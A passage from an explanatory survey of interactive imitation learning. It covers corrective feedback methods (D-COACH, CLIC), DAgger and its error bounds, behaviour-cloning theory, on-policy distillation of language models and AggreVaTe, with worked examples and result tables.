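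An inverse model, which predicts the action directly from the current and desired states, would avoid this search. Jauhri and colleagues rejected it because the teacher may specify only part of the desired state, and because there may be no single action that reaches it. Choosing the action whose predicted result is closest to the desired state works in both cases.

TIPS was compared with D-COACH on three simulated tasks, with six to eight non-expert teachers per task. TIPS agents learned faster at balancing a pole and at moving an arm to a target. Teachers also rated TIPS less mentally demanding on both tasks (0.29 against 0.49 for the pole and 0.53 against 0.63 for the arm, on a scale from 0 to 1). On a lunar lander, final performance was no better with TIPS. Teachers rated mental demand at 0.80 with both methods and frustration higher with TIPS (0.73 against 0.60). They could keep the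 lander stable but struggled to teach it to land. Errors in the forward model also produced erratic actions on the arm and the lander, which gave the teachers more to correct.

### Labels that go stale

A flaw in D-COACH's buffer is that each label improved on what the agent was doing at the time but was not necessarily the right action.

Suppose the right action in some state s is 0.8 and the policy's output π(s) is 0.2. The teacher says "more", and with e = 0.3 the agent stores the label 0.5. Later the policy's output reaches 0.8. When the agent replays the old label, training minimizes (π(s) − 0.5)² and pulls the output back towards 0.5. The label now has the same effect as telling the agent "less", even though the teacher's feedback was correct when it was given.

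The teacher can compensate only by giving further corrections. Suppose the trained policy outputs the average of all the labels stored for this state. After the first correction, it outputs 0.5. A second "more" adds the label 0.8 but raises the average only to 0.65. A third adds 0.95 and raises the average to 0.75, and a fourth adds 1.05 and raises it to 0.825. The policy needs two labels above the right action to offset the ones below it.

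The simplest remedy is to discard old corrections. D-COACH kept only the latest 200 for the pole task and 1,000 for the racing game. According to *From Action Labels to Sets*, a small buffer makes the policy overfit to recent runs and learn less efficiently. Wout and colleagues replaced only the most similar stored example when their agent already had data near the corrected state, so a new label of 0.8 would overwrite an old one of 0.5. With this method, an old label remains in use until the teacher corrects a similar state again.

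Replaying old feedback also causes a mismatch with the current policy in methods that don't use directional corrections. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes one such method, which is unrelated but confusingly named Deep COACH. The method stores each action's probability under the policy that chose it.

Lopez Bosque (2021), in *Towards Corrective Deep Imitation Learning in Data Intensive Environments*, a master's thesis at Delft, proposed a more thorough repair called BD-COACH (batched D-COACH). It brings back a model of the teacher, but this one, H(s, a), takes the action as well as the state as input. The agent stores the corrections themselves and trains H to predict them. To train the policy in a stored state, it takes the action a that the policy would choose there now and computes a new label:

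a + e·H(s, a)

At 0.2 the model should predict +1, which gives the label 0.5. At 0.8 it should predict 0, which leaves the policy unchanged. However, if the buffer contains only "more" corrections at 0.2 and 0.5, it has no evidence that the prediction should fall to 0 at 0.8. The model may keep predicting +1 until the policy overshoots and the teacher says "less". If that happens at 1.1, linear interpolation between +1 at 0.5 and −1 at 1.1 gives 0 at 0.8. The quality of the new labels therefore depends on how well the model interpolates between corrections.

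### From a corrected action to a set

CLIC (Contrastive policy Learning from Interactive Corrections), the method in *From Action Labels to Sets*, avoids the problem by treating a correction as evidence that the right action lies somewhere in a region, rather than as a single target. It trains the policy to put its probability in that region. Any-label learning did the same with a list of discrete actions.

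Let a⁻ be the agent's action and a⁺ the corrected one, which is either an exact corrective action or a directional target a⁻ + h·e. The set has to include a⁺, exclude a⁻ and contain at least one right action. The simplest such set is every action at least as close to a⁺ as to a⁻:

{a : |a − a⁺| ≤ |a − a⁻|}

With a⁻ = 0.2 and a⁺ = 0.5, the boundary is the midpoint, 0.35, and the set contains every action above it. If the policy's action has since moved to 0.8, it is still in the set, so replaying the correction doesn't push the policy back to 0.5.

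In several dimensions this set covers half the action space, which is not very informative. The CLIC-Half version therefore narrows it to a cone pointing in the direction of the correction. It generates extra pairs of better and worse actions, with the worse ones off to the sides, and keeps only actions on the better side of every pair. The tip of the cone is at a⁻ + ε(a⁺ − a⁻), and an angle α controls how wide it opens. With ε = 0.3, the setting for accurate directional corrections, the tip is at 0.29. One dimension has no sides, so the set is everything above 0.29, which again includes 0.8.

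CLIC-Circular uses a ball around the corrected action instead:

{a : |a − a⁺| ≤ (1 − ε)|a⁺ − a⁻|}

With ε = 0.5, the setting for accurate corrections, the radius is 0.15 and the set runs from 0.35 to 0.65, which excludes 0.8. The ball is suitable when the teacher gives an exact action, since other good actions should then be nearby, but a directional correction doesn't show how far away they are.

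To train on a set, CLIC uses an energy-based policy, in which a network assigns each action an energy E(s, a) and π(a | s) is proportional to exp(−E(s, a)). The agent samples actions from the current policy, adds a⁺ and a⁻, and computes a target distribution over them:

target(a) ∝ P(a is in the set) × π(a | s)

It then minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) from this target to the policy. Suppose the sampled actions are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Actions outside the set, here 0.2, get zero, and the other probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, so the target is 0, 0.75 and 0.25. Behaviour cloning would make it 0, 1 and 0, which lowers the probability of the right action, 0.8. Later, when the policy's probabilities are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, the target is about 0, 0.05 and 0.95, so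 the old correction barely changes the policy.

In practice CLIC blurs the edge of the set, because a neural network has trouble learning a sharp boundary. For a half-space, the probability of membership is

1 / (1 + exp(−(|a − a⁻| − |a − a⁺|)/T))

With T = 0.1, the value used for CLIC-Half, this is about 0.95 for the action 0.8 and about 0.05 for the action 0.2. Success rates fell when T was much smaller or much larger.

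The target also depends on the current policy. When the researchers instead gave every action in the set equal weight, performance was much worse. A set can contain many bad actions, and equal weights make the policy more likely to try them all.

### Success rates with accurate and noisy corrections

The CLIC researchers compared their method with others on four simulated robot tasks: pushing a T-shaped block into place, putting a square nut on a peg, moving a can to a bin, and lifting an object with two arms. The teacher was a scripted expert that gave a correction on every second step if its own action was far enough from the agent's. The researchers trained each method three times, for 160 episodes each time.

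Three of the baselines imitated the corrected action exactly. Diffusion Policy generates actions by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Implicit behaviour cloning uses the same kind of energy-based policy as CLIC. HG-DAgger, a method for learning from teacher takeovers, uses a simpler network that outputs one action per state. Proxy Value Propagation instead learns from pairwise preferences, training an energy-based policy to prefer a⁺ to a⁻.

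The table shows average success rates in per cent, recalculated from the results for each task because some of the printed averages don't match them. "Random noise" means the experimenters added Gaussian noise to the expert's action, and "wrong direction" means they turned the correction by 45 degrees.

| Method | Training target | Accurate | Random noise | Wrong direction | Directional only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
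| CLIC-Half | Set (cone) | 95 | 91 | 88 | 93 |
| CLIC-Circular | Set (ball) | 97 | 94 | 96 | 0 |
| Diffusion Policy | Exact action | 96 | 34 | 30 | 2 |
| Implicit behaviour cloning | Exact action | 58 | 20 | 32 | 18 |
| HG-DAgger | Exact action | 78 | 17 | 28 | not tested |
| Proxy Value Propagation | Pairwise preference | 11 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

Diffusion Policy did as well as CLIC when corrections were accurate, so there was little reason to use a set. When they were noisy, Diffusion Policy's success rate fell by about two thirds, while CLIC's hardly changed. Expressive policies are prone to this drop because they can fit each noisy label separately. In a small test with one state and two action dimensions, implicit behaviour cloning created separate energy minima at individual noisy labels, while CLIC's minimum was close to the true best action.

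The last column tests the argument about stale labels. CLIC-Half succeeded 93 per cent of the time, BD-COACH 39 per cent, and Diffusion Policy almost never. CLIC-Circular failed on all four tasks, as expected, because its set excludes the right action.

Pairwise preferences did badly even with accurate corrections. Training an energy-based policy to prefer 0.5 to 0.2 doesn't constrain the probability it gives to −0.7, where it may still put most of its probability. This matters less for a Gaussian policy, whose probability falls off evenly around a single mean. Preferring 0.5 to 0.2 then requires the mean to be above 0.35, which places it in the same half-space set as before. A Gaussian version of CLIC reached 83 per cent with accurate corrections and 65 per cent with directional ones. The table is therefore evidence only against combining pairwise preferences with very flexible policies.

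There are also reasons to expect a smaller advantage in other settings. The random noise was proportional to the distance between the expert's action and the agent's, and CLIC-Circular's ball also grows with the size of the correction, but real mistakes may not follow this pattern. The researchers also knew which kind of noise they had added, and widened CLIC-Half's cone from 30 to 100 degrees to suit it. For CLIC-Circular, they list ε = 1 in the noisy tests, which by their formula shrinks the ball to a point. Unless this is a misprint, the good results came from the blurred edge and the policy-weighted target, not from the radius.

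In the real-robot experiments, the teachers were people. When the task was to push a T-shaped block into a U-shaped one, CLIC succeeded from eight of the ten hardest starting positions, compared with three for Diffusion Policy and one for implicit behaviour cloning, though ten is a small sample. In another test, a robot learned to catch a swinging ball. The ball moved too fast for a person to demonstrate the catch, but a person could still give directional corrections. After 74 minutes of training, the robot caught the ball on the first attempt 40 per cent of the time and always within two attempts.

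### Sets for diffusion policies

Diffusion policies usually output an action chunk, a sequence of actions that the robot carries out before it takes its next observation. They don't provide the probability of a chunk, which CLIC's loss requires. *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to train them on sets without that probability.

When the teacher takes over, the robot carries out the teacher's actions, but the system also computes the actions the policy would have taken. Each step of the chunk therefore has a teacher action a⁺ and a policy action a⁻. Each pair defines a ball around a⁺ with radius r·|a⁺ − a⁻|, where r is between 0 and 1, and a chunk belongs to the set if every action in it lies in the ball for its step.

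The system then generates chunks from the current policy. After each denoising step, it replaces any action outside its ball with the teacher's action. With r = 0.5 and the earlier pair of 0.2 and 0.5, a generated action of 0.42 would stay unchanged, while 0.8 would become 0.5. The final chunks are within the set but still close to what the policy already does.

These chunks become the training examples. As in an ordinary diffusion policy, the system adds a known amount of noise ε to a chunk A and trains the network to predict that noise:

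loss = average of |ε − ε̂(noisy A, observation, noise level)|²

Here ε̂ is the network's prediction. Behaviour cloning uses the same loss, but with the teacher's chunk as A every time.

Li and colleagues tested the method on the same four simulated tasks, this time with camera images as input. The pairwise baseline, DP-DPO, added a preference loss to Diffusion Policy. The average success rates, again in per cent, were:

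| Method | Policy type | Training target | Accurate | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy | Diffusion | Set | 91.8 | 86.5 |
| Diffusion Policy | Diffusion | Exact action | 87.8 | 71.1 |
| DP-DPO | Diffusion | Exact action and preference | 69.1 | 62.1 |
| CLIC | Energy-based | Set | 77.2 | 60.6 |
| Implicit behaviour cloning | Energy-based | Exact action | 55.9 | 29.3 |

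Sets beat exact labels within each type of policy, and the gap was larger with noise. But CLIC, which had been far ahead of Diffusion Policy with noisy corrections in the earlier experiment, was behind it in this one. The two experiments differed in several ways, including the input, the type of robot command and the use of chunks, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most. The results do show that the type of policy can matter as much as the type of label.

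On a real robot, Li and colleagues trained a set-supervised diffusion policy and an ordinary one on 50 demonstrations of the T-shaped block task, and neither succeeded in any of the 40 hardest cases. After they added 40 episodes of corrections, the set-supervised policy succeeded in 35 of the 40 cases and the ordinary one in 23. However, the teacher had corrected the set-supervised policy's mistakes, so the data may have suited that policy better.

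### What a wider set costs

An accurate corrective action immediately identifies the right action for one state, while a set only narrows the possibilities. A correction of "more" or "less" can at best halve the range of possible values, so locating an action to within 1 per cent of the range takes at least seven corrections for each dimension. CLIC's proof that the sets shrink until only right actions remain assumes that the teacher can keep correcting the same state. In a continuous state space, the same state almost never recurs, so the method relies on the network to generalize corrections to similar states.

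In simulations with accurate corrective actions, CLIC-Half took about 31,200 steps to get close to its final success rate, and Diffusion Policy took 32,900, so using a set didn't slow learning down. With directional corrections, CLIC-Half needed 43,400 steps, or 39 per cent more. These figures count task steps rather than corrections, and the expert gave no correction when the agent was close enough, so the extra work for a teacher could be more or less than 39 per cent.

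The set has to contain a right action, so a designer can't make it very small to reduce the number of corrections needed. When the corrections were 45 degrees off, CLIC-Half did worse if its cone was narrower than 90 degrees, because the right action could then fall outside it. With accurate corrections, it did worse once the cone was wider than 120 degrees. The approach also adds computing time. Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy spent about 38 per cent of its training time generating chunks.

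Experiments with simulated teachers may also be misleading about how many corrections people would need to give. Wout and colleagues found that their method performed better than COACH when simulated teachers made mistakes, but they found no significant difference on the two simpler tasks when four people taught the agents. They noted that a person who sees that a correction hasn't done enough can repeat it.

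## Asking for labels on the states the learner reaches

Behaviour cloning provides no corrections for the learner's own mistakes, because a competent teacher rarely gets into the situations they lead to.

Suppose a teacher drives down the middle of a lane for an hour and a learner is trained to copy the driving. When the learner takes over, it steers slightly wrong and drifts half a metre to the left. None of the recorded examples show the car there, so the learner is more likely to steer wrong again, and each mistake takes it further from anything the teacher did. Researchers call this compounding error. Welte and Rayyes (2025), in *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, attribute it to covariate shift, a mismatch between the distribution of states in the training data and the distribution the learner produces when it acts. They recommend that people correct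 robot hands during operation, though few researchers have tried this with hands.

### How fast errors can compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts a sequence one item at a time, using the previous item as input. In a simple case with the same arithmetic, a learner has to write a thousand 1s by copying the previous digit, and it miscopies one time in a thousand on average. If someone always shows it the correct previous digit, it makes one mistake on average. If it copies its own last digit, a slip makes it write 0s until another slip switches it back to 1s, and it gets about 284 digits wrong on average.

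There is also a general bound. Let J be the total cost a policy can expect over an episode of T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the learner's error rate on the teacher's states, meaning how often it would choose a different action there. Then

J(learner) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

Until its first mistake, the learner visits the same states as the teacher would, so the chance of any mistake in an episode is at most Tε. After that mistake, the training data doesn't guarantee anything about what the learner will do, and it may incur the full cost at each of up to T steps. The penalty is therefore at most T²ε. With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, this bound is 1,000, which is the worst total cost possible, so a learner that agrees with the teacher 99.9 per cent of the time has no guarantee. Ross and Bagnell had earlier constructed a task in which the cost of cloning grows this fast.

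### DAgger step by step

In the 2011 paper, Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which collects labels in the states the learner reaches:

1. The teacher performs the task, and a supervised learning algorithm trains a first policy on the recorded states and actions.
2. The learner performs the task with its current policy, mistakes included, and the system records every state it visits.
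3. The teacher labels each of these states with a corrective action.
4. The system adds the new labels to all the earlier ones.
5. The algorithm trains a new policy on the whole dataset, and the process returns to step 2.

After a fixed number of rounds, the system keeps the policy that performs best in validation. The labels in step 3 do not affect the run that produced them. If the car drifts left and the teacher's label is "steer right", the car still follows the learner's steering, so the dataset comes to include states at the edge of the road.

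The first few policies can be so bad that they visit states no later policy will reach. Ross and colleagues therefore allow a variant in which the teacher chooses some of the actions during step 2, with a probability that falls from round to round. In the basic version, the teacher is in control only in the first round. In both versions, the teacher labels every recorded state, which is a lot of work for a person, and in later variants the teacher labels only some of them.

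### Why DAgger trains on all its data

If DAgger trained only on the latest labels, the learner could learn to recover from the left edge of the road but forget how to drive in the middle, then do the reverse in the next round. The proof that training on the labels from all rounds so far avoids this comes from online learning, a branch of learning theory in which an algorithm makes repeated choices without knowing what it will face next.

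In each round of online learning, the algorithm picks a policy and then observes that policy's loss. The loss function may change between rounds. The algorithm's average regret is its average loss minus the average loss of the single policy that would have done best over all the rounds. A no-regret algorithm's average regret approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

DAgger fits this description if the loss in each round is the surrogate loss, or disagreement with the teacher, on the states that the current policy visits. Suppose five successive policies disagree with the teacher in 30, 12, 6, 4 and 3 per cent of the states they visit. The average is 11 per cent. If one policy could have achieved 2 per cent on all those states together, the average regret is 9 percentage points. As the regret shrinks, the average approaches what the best single policy could achieve. At least one policy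 in the sequence must do as well as the average, with its loss measured on the states it visits itself. Behaviour cloning can't control the loss on the states its own policy visits.

Training on all the data means choosing the policy that would have done best over all the rounds so far. Online learning theorists call this rule Follow-the-Leader, and it has no regret when the surrogate loss is strongly convex (roughly, when it curves upwards everywhere like a bowl). A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so the proof doesn't cover most current systems. The guarantee also depends on whether the learner can imitate the teacher. If no available policy agrees with the teacher on the collected states, zero regret means only that the learner matches the best of them, which still imitates the teacher poorly.

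### Swapping teacher and learner one step at a time

Low disagreement on the learner's own states leads to a better bound on cost. The proof compares a series of drivers who share an episode. With three steps, the series is:

- teacher, teacher, teacher
- learner, teacher, teacher
- learner, learner, teacher
- learner, learner, learner

The difference in cost between the last line and the first is J(learner) − J(teacher), which equals the sum of the differences between neighbouring lines. Two neighbouring lines differ in only one step. The learner drives in both before that step, so they reach the same states, and the teacher drives in both after it. The difference in cost therefore comes from replacing one teacher action with one learner action. It is zero if the two actions agree and at most u if they disagree, where u is the largest increase in cost-to-go that a single wrong action can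 cause when the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. This u is the task's recoverability, and a small value means mistakes are easy to undo.

If ε is now the learner's error rate on its own states, the T differences add up to at most u·T·ε. For DAgger the result is

J(learner) ≤ J(teacher) + u·T·ε + O(1)

where O(1) is a constant that covers the remaining regret. With T = 1,000, ε = 0.001 and u = 5, the main term is 5 instead of 1,000.

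The comparison is too favorable to DAgger, because ε is measured on the teacher's states in the cloning bound and on the learner's states in this one. The learner's states include awkward ones where imitating the teacher may be much harder. If ε were 0.2 on the learner's states, the main term would be 1,000 again. The proof also requires a number of rounds that grows roughly with u·T, which is about 5,000 in this example, ignoring constants and logarithms.

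Also, u is not always small. If a driver can get back to the middle of the lane within five steps, u is at most 5. On a cliff road, a single wrong action can ruin the rest of the episode even if the teacher takes over at once, so u can be as large as T. The main term is then T²ε, and DAgger's advantage disappears.

### The early experiments

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on *Super Tux Kart*, a racing game, on a track floating in space that the kart could fall off. A person supplied the steering labels. The learner was a linear rule that computed a steering angle from the pixels of a 25 × 19 image, five times a second. Cloning didn't improve as the teacher drove more laps, because the laps were all much alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With SMILe, an earlier method that chooses at random among policies from different rounds, the kart still fell off about twice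 per lap after 20 rounds of one lap each. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

In *Super Mario Bros.*, the teacher was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, so it could label any number of states. The learner chose which of four buttons to press. Cloning stopped improving here too. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the cloned Mario often got stuck against one, with no example of how to get past it. With DAgger, the learner reached such positions during training, got labels for them and learned to free itself. After 20 rounds it travelled an average of 2,980 on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long. When the teacher also took half the actions in round 2, a quarter in round 3 and so on, the average rose slightly to 3,030, possibly because the data then contained fewer states with Mario stuck in the same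 place.

In the last test, the learner read handwritten words letter by letter, using its guess for one letter as a clue to the next. A classifier that read each letter separately got 82 per cent right. One that trained with the correct previous letter got 83.6 per cent, and DAgger, which trained with the learner's own guesses, got 85.5 per cent. The gain is modest, as one might expect when an earlier mistake affects only a small part of the input.

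### When cloning avoids the quadratic penalty

For over a decade, many researchers took T²ε as a reason to expect cloning to need far more data than DAgger on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this doesn't follow. They assume that the teacher's policy is among those the learner can represent, and they study cloning with the usual log loss, −log π(a* | s). If the teacher always takes the same action in the same state, then with n demonstrations the learner's shortfall in total reward is at most about

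R · log(number of candidate policies) / n

where R is the largest total reward possible in an episode. If each step can earn up to 1, then R = T and the shortfall grows with T, not T².

The argument considers whole episodes instead of single steps. A candidate policy that would disagree with the teacher somewhere in 5 per cent of episodes has a 0.95²⁰⁰ chance, or about 1 in 28,500, of agreeing throughout 200 demonstrations. This chance doesn't depend on episode length, so demonstrations eliminate such policies equally fast on long and short tasks. It also doesn't matter whether the teacher or the learner chooses the actions, because both visit the same states until they first disagree. If a policy with this 5 per cent rate does survive, at worst it loses all the reward in those episodes, which averages 50 out of a possible 1,000 per episode when T = 1,000.

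The T²ε bound is still correct, but it can be far too high. If the policy disagrees with the teacher at one step in each bad episode, ε is 0.00005 and T²ε is again 50. If it disagrees at every step of those episodes, ε is 0.05 and T²ε is 50,000, although the true loss is still at most 50. The older analysis combined the largest error rate with the greatest damage per error, but the two don't occur together.

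A learner that counts disagreements gets a similar guarantee, but only if it fits the demonstrations perfectly. With the log loss, the guarantee weakens gradually as the fit worsens, because the sum of the log losses over an episode measures how probable the policy makes the whole episode.

Foster and colleagues also constructed a task with two states, two actions and u = 1 in which every algorithm must lose at least a constant times T/n, even if it can ask the teacher about every state the learner visits. So no interactive method can beat cloning on every task that meets their assumptions.

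Interaction can still help on particular tasks. If the learner has a separate policy for each time step and the policies share nothing, the penalty for cloning is quadratic again and DAgger can do better. Foster and colleagues also describe a two-step task in which the teacher's first action follows a complicated random rule, but the right second action makes up for any first one. Cloning has to learn the rule, while DAgger only has to learn the second action. In a similar example, AggreVaTe, a successor to DAgger in which the teacher also reveals the loss each action would lead to, beats both.

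Experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game varied T from 50 to 500 and scaled the rewards so that the teacher's total was always about 1. On this scale, the shortfall hardly changed with T, and in the Atari game it fell slightly. It grew with T when a language model had to close brackets in the right order, but in that task a longer sequence also requires a more complicated policy. The learners all had the same network architecture as their teachers, so they could represent their teachers' policies. In *Super Tux Kart*, by contrast, a linear steering rule with a 25 × 19 image as input probably can't represent a human driver's policy, which may be why more laps didn't help.

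### Counting labels instead of episodes

Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, accept this result but object to measuring the teacher's effort in episodes, as Foster and colleagues do. An interactive teacher who labels an episode of 1,000 steps has to give 1,000 labels, many of them for nearly identical states. Li and Zhang count labelled states instead.

Their algorithm, STAGGER, runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the run, asks the teacher for the right action there, and updates the policy before the next run. After N labels, its shortfall is at most about

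u · T · log(number of candidate policies) / N

Cloning with the same number of labels gets only N/T complete demonstrations, so its bound is the same except that R replaces u. With R = 1,000 and u = 5, STAGGER's bound is 200 times smaller. An interactive label usually takes more effort than a recorded one, because the teacher has to respond to an unfamiliar state instead of carrying on with the task. If it takes C times as much effort, STAGGER has the better bound as long as C is well below R/u.

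In experiments on four simulated control tasks with T = 1,000, the advantage was much smaller than 200-fold. STAGGER matched or beat cloning with half as many labels on several tasks, and the gain was smaller on the easier ones. STAGGER also needs 1,200 episodes to collect 1,200 labels, while a teacher who demonstrates the task provides that many in little more than one. Li and Zhang assume that the learner can be run as often as needed, which is reasonable in a simulator but not for a robot that can break.

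Starting with demonstrations and then asking the teacher for labels can work better than either alone. Li and Zhang illustrate this with a path along a cliff edge. The teacher walks along the edge and occasionally slips onto a safe slope, then climbs straight back. A wrong step on the edge is fatal, while a wrong step on the slope leads to a rest area that the teacher never enters. A cloned policy that ends up in the rest area therefore has no demonstrations of how to leave. STAGGER can request labels there, but its early policies keep falling off the cliff. WARM-STAGGER, which combines the two methods, learns the edge from demonstrations and needs only a few interactive labels to learn to leave the rest area. In a simulation with 200 edge states and 1,000 slope states, starting with 800 demonstrated labels made it much more efficient than either pure method. On the four control tasks, a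 suitable mixture also beat both when each interactive label was counted as two recorded ones.

### Labelling every token a student writes

Language models now learn from one another in much the same way. A model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text so far is the state, and the next token is the action. In distillation, a student model, usually the smaller one, learns to imitate a teacher model. Training the student on text the teacher wrote is behaviour cloning. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher evaluates each token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares behaviour cloning to watching a chess grandmaster, whose games contain positions a novice will rarely reach, and on-policy distillation to having a teacher grade every move of the novice's own games.

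The training loss is typically the average, over the student's own text h, of the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence

Σ π(a | h) log [π(a | h) / teacher(a | h)]

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens. Suppose the student gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the teacher gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The divergence is about 0.78, and it falls as the student moves probability from the first token to the second. According to *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026), some versions use the whole vocabulary, some use only the most likely tokens, and the cheapest uses only the token the student actually wrote. In that version, a student that wrote the first token would get a score of log(0.1/0.6) ≈ −1.79, and one that wrote the second would get log(0.8/0.3) ≈ +0.98.

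*Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) describes these scores as a dense reward, but when each score affects only the token it refers to, the student still uses them as labels. The student normally trains on fresh text at every step, whereas DAgger builds up a dataset. Labels are also easy to obtain, since the teacher is a program and can evaluate every token.

In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers of the Qwen3 models compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already trained on a teacher's text. The scores are percentages:

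| Test | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 42.8 | 55.5 | 65.5 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 92.4 | 94.8 | 97.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| GPU hours | not given | 17,920 | 1,800 |

In the Qwen3 comparison, on-policy distillation did better than reinforcement learning on all four tests, with about a tenth of the computing time. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab replicated the recipe, also with a fraction of the compute that reinforcement learning uses. But the method needs a stronger teacher, and reinforcement learning doesn't. The Qwen3 comparison also didn't include a model trained only on more of the teacher's text, so it doesn't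 show how much of the gain came from labelling the student's own text.

### When the teacher is out of its depth

*Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) points out that DAgger's argument applies to language models only if the teacher's behaviour in the student's states is worth imitating. Liu, Lou and colleagues found in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) that as the student's text gets longer, the teacher becomes less confident and distinguishes less sharply between good and bad next tokens. When they rewarded the student for choosing tokens after which the teacher would be more confident, a 7-billion-parameter student gained an average of 2.57 points on six mathematics and programming tests.

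A disagreement over one token may also be trivial, or too large to fix by correcting that token alone. Jiang and Ferraro (2026), in *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance*, found that about 30 per cent of the tokens with a high loss reflected little divergence, and many were probably differences in wording. Ignoring these tokens raised average accuracy only from 47.8 to 48.2 per cent, while spreading the teacher's guidance over several upcoming tokens raised it to 52.2 per cent.

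The difficulty is greater for language-model agents, which carry out tasks over many turns. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) argues against labelling every step, because many of an agent's actions turn out to be right or wrong only later. Zhao and Yu (2026), in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, tested whether such students fail because they drift into states that the teacher can't handle. They let the teacher take over where it and an untrained student disagreed most. The teacher finished simulated household tasks 44.2 per cent of the time, against 39.9 per cent for the student from the same states. The figures were 10.2 against 6.1 per cent for online shopping and 27.5 against 18.6 per cent for science experiments. Zhao and Yu conclude that compounding error doesn't fully explain the failures. But the teacher still failed most of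 the time in all three settings, so drift may well remain part of the problem.

They attribute this to the teacher evaluating each token without seeing how the episode ends. Looking around the room again is reasonable each time, but a household episode allows only 30 turns. After ordinary on-policy distillation, the student still ran out of turns in about a third of household and science episodes and more than half of shopping episodes.

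Zhao and Yu therefore changed the labels. They showed the teacher one of its own successful takeovers and had it evaluate the student's text again. The teacher then gave lower probabilities to hesitation and needless searching. They trained a copy of the teacher to give these revised evaluations without seeing the takeover, and used it to label the student's text in ordinary on-policy distillation. With a 4-billion-parameter student, success rose from 65.8 to 81.9 per cent on household tasks, from 34.6 to 55.9 per cent on shopping and from 34.6 to 47.8 per cent on science. Each result comes from a single training run, but the new labels also beat three competing methods in all twelve combinations of teacher, student and task tested.

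## What a label leaves out about the cost of a mistake

A corrective action identifies the right choice in a state, but it doesn't show how much worse the other choices are. One wrong turn may delay a car by a second and another may wreck it, but a learner that counts disagreements treats them as equal. Treating them as equal matters only when the learner can't match every label, because its policy is too simple or it has too little data. Training then determines which labels it gets wrong.

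Suppose policy A disagrees with the teacher in 10 per cent of the states it visits, and each disagreement adds 1 second of delay. Policy B disagrees in only 2 per cent, but each disagreement adds 50 seconds. Counting disagreements favours B, but the expected delay per state is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 seconds for A and 0.02 × 50 = 1 second for B. Over 100 steps, A finishes 10 seconds behind the teacher and B 100 seconds behind. By the argument behind DAgger's bound, these totals are exact if the delay from each disagreement is the increase in cost-to-go when the teacher takes over immediately afterwards.

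DAgger's guarantee also ranks these two policies in the wrong order. Its factor u, the recoverability, is the most time a single mistake in the task can lose, here at least 50 seconds. With u = 50, the upper bound on loss is 5 seconds per step for A and 1 second per step for B.

### Off the edge of the cliff

*Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) describes a car learning to drive near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, steering no longer matters and the teacher always chooses "straight", which is very easy to imitate. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a policy that drives off the cliff at the first step and then goes straight may disagree with the teacher only once, for an error rate of 0.1 per cent. A policy that stays on the road but steers a little differently than the teacher in 5 per cent of states has an error rate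 50 times as high.

DAgger can make the problem worse, because it collects labels wherever the learner goes. If the early policies drive off the cliff, the dataset fills up with states where "straight" is the correct label, and a policy that always goes straight fits nearly all of them. Ross and Bagnell argue that even a crude estimate of the cost-to-go, such as one that only reflects that driving off the cliff is very bad, could lead to a better policy.

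### Letting the teacher finish the run

Their algorithm, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), measures these costs:

1. The learner performs the task with its current policy until a randomly chosen step t.
2. In the state s that it has reached, it tries some action a, which need not be the one that it or the teacher would choose.
3. The teacher takes over and finishes the task.
4. The system records s, t and a with the cost-to-go, meaning everything the run cost from step t onward.
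5. After a batch of such runs, the system adds the new records to all the earlier ones, trains a new policy on the whole dataset and returns to step 1.

In the first round, the teacher is also in control before step t. At the end, the system keeps the policy that did best in validation, as DAgger does.

Step 5 uses a cost-sensitive classifier, which minimizes the total cost of its choices instead of the number of wrong ones. Suppose the cost-to-go in some state is 3 for steering left, 4 for steering right and 60 for going straight. The label "left" marks the other two actions as equally wrong. With the costs, the classifier is penalized according to how much more each action costs than steering left, which is 1 for steering right and 57 for going straight. If it can't avoid every mistake, it makes the ones that add the least to the total cost.

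A single run shows the cost of only one action, but the classifier needs the costs of all three. One simple solution from Ross and Bagnell is to fit a model that predicts the cost-to-go from the state, the step and the action. The policy then picks the action with the lowest predicted cost. Trying actions uniformly at random is enough to train the model, though Ross and Bagnell call this inefficient.

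Retraining on the whole dataset every round becomes slow with large neural networks. Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017), in *Deeply AggreVaTeD*, replaced it with small gradient updates. In the simplest case, where the policy stores a separate probability for each action in each state, one of their updates is

new π(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) × exp(−η·Q(s, a))

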